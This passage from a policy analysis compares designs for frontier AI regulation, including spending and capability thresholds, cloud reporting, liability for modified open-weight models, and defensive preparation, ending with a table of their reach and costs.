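A developer might try to evade the rules by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat linked companies as one, such as the tests of common control in banking law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. Their reply is sound if the law is drafted well. The FRONTIER Act adds together the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, but its July text defines an affiliate as a company that controls or is controlled by another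 "through an intermediary". Read literally, that might leave out a subsidiary that a company owns directly. A court would probably resist that reading, and Congress could easily fix the wording.

The choice between spending and revenue as the financial measure also affects which laboratories a rule covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger counts only spending, so it would fully cover a laboratory that had spent $3 billion in a year and sold nothing. The FRONTIER Act's revenue test would exempt that laboratory from the heavier duties.

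### The small firm with a dangerous model

An obvious objection to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is that a small company could build something dangerous. At the rental prices assumed earlier, a developer could rent enough chips for seven training runs of 10^26 operations each in a year for $980 million. If it spent little on anything else, it would stay below their sample spending threshold, although California would count it as a frontier developer after the first run. Most developers also spend heavily on staff and experiments, so few could do that many runs without crossing the threshold. But a rule on large organisations can still miss some developers that a compute threshold would cover.

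Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous capabilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons. They argue that rules on the largest developers would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would pose risks that older ones don't, and society would still need to learn about those risks early. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" to the danger those rules would leave.

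Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that another entity-based rule might cover smaller firms if only a manageable number of them could build the dangerous systems, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. They also consider having governments restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but that would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are most confident about strengthening hospitals, power grids and other essential services against attack.

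The first part of this answer is convincing, because a rule can be worth having even if it covers only some of the risk. But the second part doesn't solve the displacement problem. Their proposal replaces a boundary around certain models with a boundary around certain companies, and dangerous work can still move outside it. It is therefore not perimeter-wide in the sense Hanson and colleagues meant when they proposed similar requirements for a given loan, no matter who holds it.

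### Testing for danger directly

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous capability, regardless of who made it or how much compute it took. In principle, this comes closest to covering all risky development. ARI's blueprint starts with compute and spending tests but proposes that the regulator eventually adopt a capability-based definition, with help from CAISI, the federal testing centre.

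Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law covering only models known to be dangerous would give developers a reason not to check whether their models are dangerous. Experts also disagree about which behaviours count as dangerous and how to measure them. Some of the worst properties might emerge during training, when nobody can test the model reliably. A regulator would have to settle these hard scientific questions before it could establish whether the law applied.

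Government testing would reduce the incentive to avoid finding risks, but it requires staff. The Future Society's assumptions imply that five testers need about four months for a 10^25 FLOP model and just over five months for a 10^26 FLOP model. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply about 17 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026, and another 15 or so between 10^25 and 10^26. Testing only the models above 10^26 FLOP would take about 38 full-time testers. Testing both groups would take about 63, which is still manageable.

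Modified models would overwhelm such an agency. Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 versions of Llama at the end of 2024, and spending one working day on each would take over 360 inspectors a full year. Automated tests could screen most of them cheaply, but only if people uploaded their models publicly, and a criminal who fine-tunes a model at home has no reason to upload it.

Private testers could add capacity. ARI thinks the government could keep enough expertise but probably not enough staff to examine every developer continuously as the industry grows. It would let accredited private organisations take over part of the work in stages. In the final stage, the government would assign one of each developer's two examiners and still conduct some examinations itself. Anthropic's leaked draft was looser and let evaluators certify themselves. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted by Hashim, warned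 that these evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that because there are only roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment market from scratch. That advantage shrinks as a law covers more developers. The FRONTIER Act would share some of the enforcement work with states by letting their attorneys general opt in to receive reports and seek penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

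### What cloud and chip companies could report

Companies that rent out chips could help check the compute figures that developers report. They know who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, though they generally can't see what the chips are calculating.

Suppose a developer needs 2,400 H100s for four months to perform 10^25 operations. If it rented them all from one provider, that provider would see a customer using nearly seven million chip-hours. If the developer divides the run equally among four providers, each rents out 600 chips for about $3.5 million, and the customer could just as well be a company running a popular chatbot. A regulator could detect the whole run only by collecting reports from all four providers and working out that the four customers were the same company.

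Reporting would help most with training runs spread across many sites, provided that one agency combined the reports. It could also reveal training abroad if the rule covered the foreign data centres of domestic cloud companies, and it would begin to show how much computing power Chinese developers rent. Developers that owned their chips would escape reporting unless chip sellers also had to report large purchases.

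The threshold for reports determines how intrusive the system is. To catch each quarter of the divided run, providers would have to report every customer who rented 600 chips for four months, and most of those customers would be doing ordinary work. Catching fine-tunes would require far more reporting. Based on the earlier estimate of its size, DeepSeek's fine-tune of a Qwen model on examples from R1 would cost about $4,300 in rented chips. A system that covered purchases of that size would record the business of almost every serious AI user, including universities and the developers' competitors. The records would also attract spies.

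Researchers have proposed building some of the checks into the hardware. A chip could confirm which country it is in, which would help detect smuggling. It could also save occasional snapshots of the model it is training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records. The snapshots would be stronger evidence than a rental bill, but customers would have to trust that nobody could use the feature to steal their models. Chips already sold might lack these features, and Huawei would have little reason to adopt an American design. These checks would not help with a model already downloaded onto a home computer.

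### Duties on people who modify and use models

A law can cover fine-tuners by treating them as developers. Under a draft statute by Ball, anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model's parameters is the developer of the resulting model. This closes the gap left by the European one-third test.

But if every developer had duties, that definition would also impose them on students and small businesses. Legislators would need an exemption, and one based on size or compute would reopen the gap. Exempting changes that don't affect safety would work better in principle, but someone would still have to test the model to find out whether a change qualified.

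Rules on use would reach even further. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that it could have covered a small business advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill addressed discrimination rather than catastrophes, so it is not a direct test of a safety law, but it shows how easily a rule on use can reach people who have never trained a model. Users would also struggle to detect some of the dangers, such as a model that deceives them.

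Liability is another way to extend a law's reach. Several senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse them, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Anyone who might have to pay for the harm would have a reason to prevent it without waiting for a regulator to write detailed instructions. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a frontier developer's blueprint for regulation, thought liability for severe harms would give the blueprint's other duties real consequences. The blueprint stated liability only as a principle and left others to work out the legal standard.

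The dispute over the SAFE AI Act also centres on liability. Critics say the discussion draft, which Targeted News Service dates to December 2, would make developers liable for later modified versions of their models and so end open-weight release. The sponsors don't seem to have answered this in public. The November press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, which predates the draft, describes safety duties for frontier laboratories, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. It doesn't mention open-weight models or liability for modified versions. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments.

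How much harm such a provision would do depends on the standard of liability. If there is a one in a thousand chance each year that someone uses a modified version of a model to cause $1 billion in damage, the expected cost is $1 million a year. Amazon could pay that, but a university that gave its model away could not easily. A developer also can't recall downloaded copies, so the risk would continue as long as people kept using them.

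If developers were liable whenever a modified model caused harm, many American developers would probably stop publishing weights, so the claim that open-weight release would end is plausible. That claim would be exaggerated if developers were liable only for carelessness, because a developer could defend itself by showing that it had tried to create dangerous versions before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Legislators can also limit which harms count. For example, the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly accessible and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

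Ending American open-weight releases would also do little to limit what criminals can download. The strongest downloadable model would still be Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and some businesses that now use American models would switch to it or another Chinese model. A broad rule would therefore push some work abroad that had stayed in the United States under a narrow rule.

Researchers would lose more. They need access to a model's parameters to study how it works internally or to test whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning, and a company's public interface usually doesn't allow either. In the summer of 2026, more than 250 organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter asking policymakers to use targeted measures against real risks instead of sweeping restrictions on open-weight models. Some signatories sell chips or cloud services to people who run these models, so they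 also have a commercial interest.

In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) argues that safety bills too often assume that one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what people do with it later. In recent California debates, open-source developers explained to lawmakers why this assumption doesn't fit their work, and won changes that, in Slater's view, preserved openness without giving up the safety goals. But many volunteer developer communities don't have lawyers to follow every bill.

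### Preparing for what will spread anyway

Governments can reduce the harm from a dangerous model without knowing who built it. They can help hospitals install security updates faster, make DNA-synthesis companies check orders for dangerous sequences, and keep backup systems for power and water. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, Ball and Ramakrishnan want enormous investment in such defences, including the defensive use of frontier models.

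Suppose 100 units of dangerous work would take place outside the rules anyway, and a law displaces another 30. Stopping all displacement would remove 30 units. Better defences that cut the harm from every unit by a third would remove the equivalent of about 43, because they also reduce harm from diffusion, the 100 units that would occur anyway. Most of the outside activity described so far looks like diffusion, so better defences are more valuable than they would seem if evasion were the only concern.

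Preparation also has limits. Defenders have to know what to prepare for, and much of that knowledge comes from testing the strongest models. Preparation may not be enough against attacks that are cheap to repeat and expensive to stop. It can also conflict with release approval, because a regulator that holds back a frontier model for two months also keeps the model from defenders, unless they get early access.

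### The case for staying narrow

Defenders of narrow thresholds can accept that their rules miss a great deal, because their best argument is that a regulator learns and achieves more by watching a few companies closely than by watching hundreds from a distance. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would contain roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. An agency with 100 inspectors could assign 20 to each of those companies, but only two to each if it had to cover 50. ARI wants a permanent oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, and a team of 20 could plausibly do that work.

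Those five companies are also likely to encounter new dangers first, as Pilz and colleagues argued, so requiring them to report what they find would help others prepare. A narrow rule also covers most of the places where someone could steal a frontier model's weights or its developer could lose control of it.

Narrow rules can also be strict, because legislators can require five rich companies to meet binding standards, admit government examiners and stop training in an emergency, but would hesitate to impose the same duties on a university. ARI's blueprint would impose strict duties of this kind. Companies would file quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research, and report major changes within four business days. The government could order a temporary halt immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

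Defenders of compute thresholds also argue that wider rules would push more development elsewhere. A frontier company can't easily hide or do without enormous data centres, and compliance costs it relatively little. A small developer can more easily move, work anonymously or publish its model from another country. Widening a rule therefore adds the developers most able and most likely to leave, so legislators who want to limit displacement should begin with those who have the fewest alternatives.

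This case is strong for accidents inside frontier companies and much weaker for misuse of models that anyone can download. It also weakens with time. ARI's whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. If the compute needed for a given task fell by two-thirds every year until then, work that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 5 × 10^21, or roughly $7,000 of chip rental at current prices. A nine-year extrapolation is too uncertain to take literally, but even a much slower fall would make the original five companies a small part of the problem.

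The table compares how far each design would reach work in the four places where it might go.

| Design | Modified models | Open-weight and smaller models | Runs spread over many sites | Other countries | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower or adjustable compute threshold | Little; most fine-tunes use too little compute | Covers more new models, but can't recall old ones | Counts the whole run, if the developer reports honestly | Only if the law follows the developer or its sales | Compliance by smaller developers |
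| Rules on large developers | Only changes made by large companies | Only large companies' models | Covers a large company's run, but not a volunteer network's | Can follow a domestic company's training abroad | Smaller developers go unwatched |
| Tested capability | Yes, if inspectors know the model exists | Yes, if they test it before release | Yes, once there is a model to test | Only with access to the model | Many inspectors |
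| Cloud and chip reporting | Almost none | Large new runs only | Strong, if one agency combines the reports | Partial, through domestic cloud companies | Surveillance of customers |
| Duties on modifiers and users | Yes on paper, but hard to enforce in private | Discourages domestic release if liability is strict | Little | Little; may push open release abroad | Burdens on small firms, less open research |
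| Preparation | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm | Public money; stops no development |
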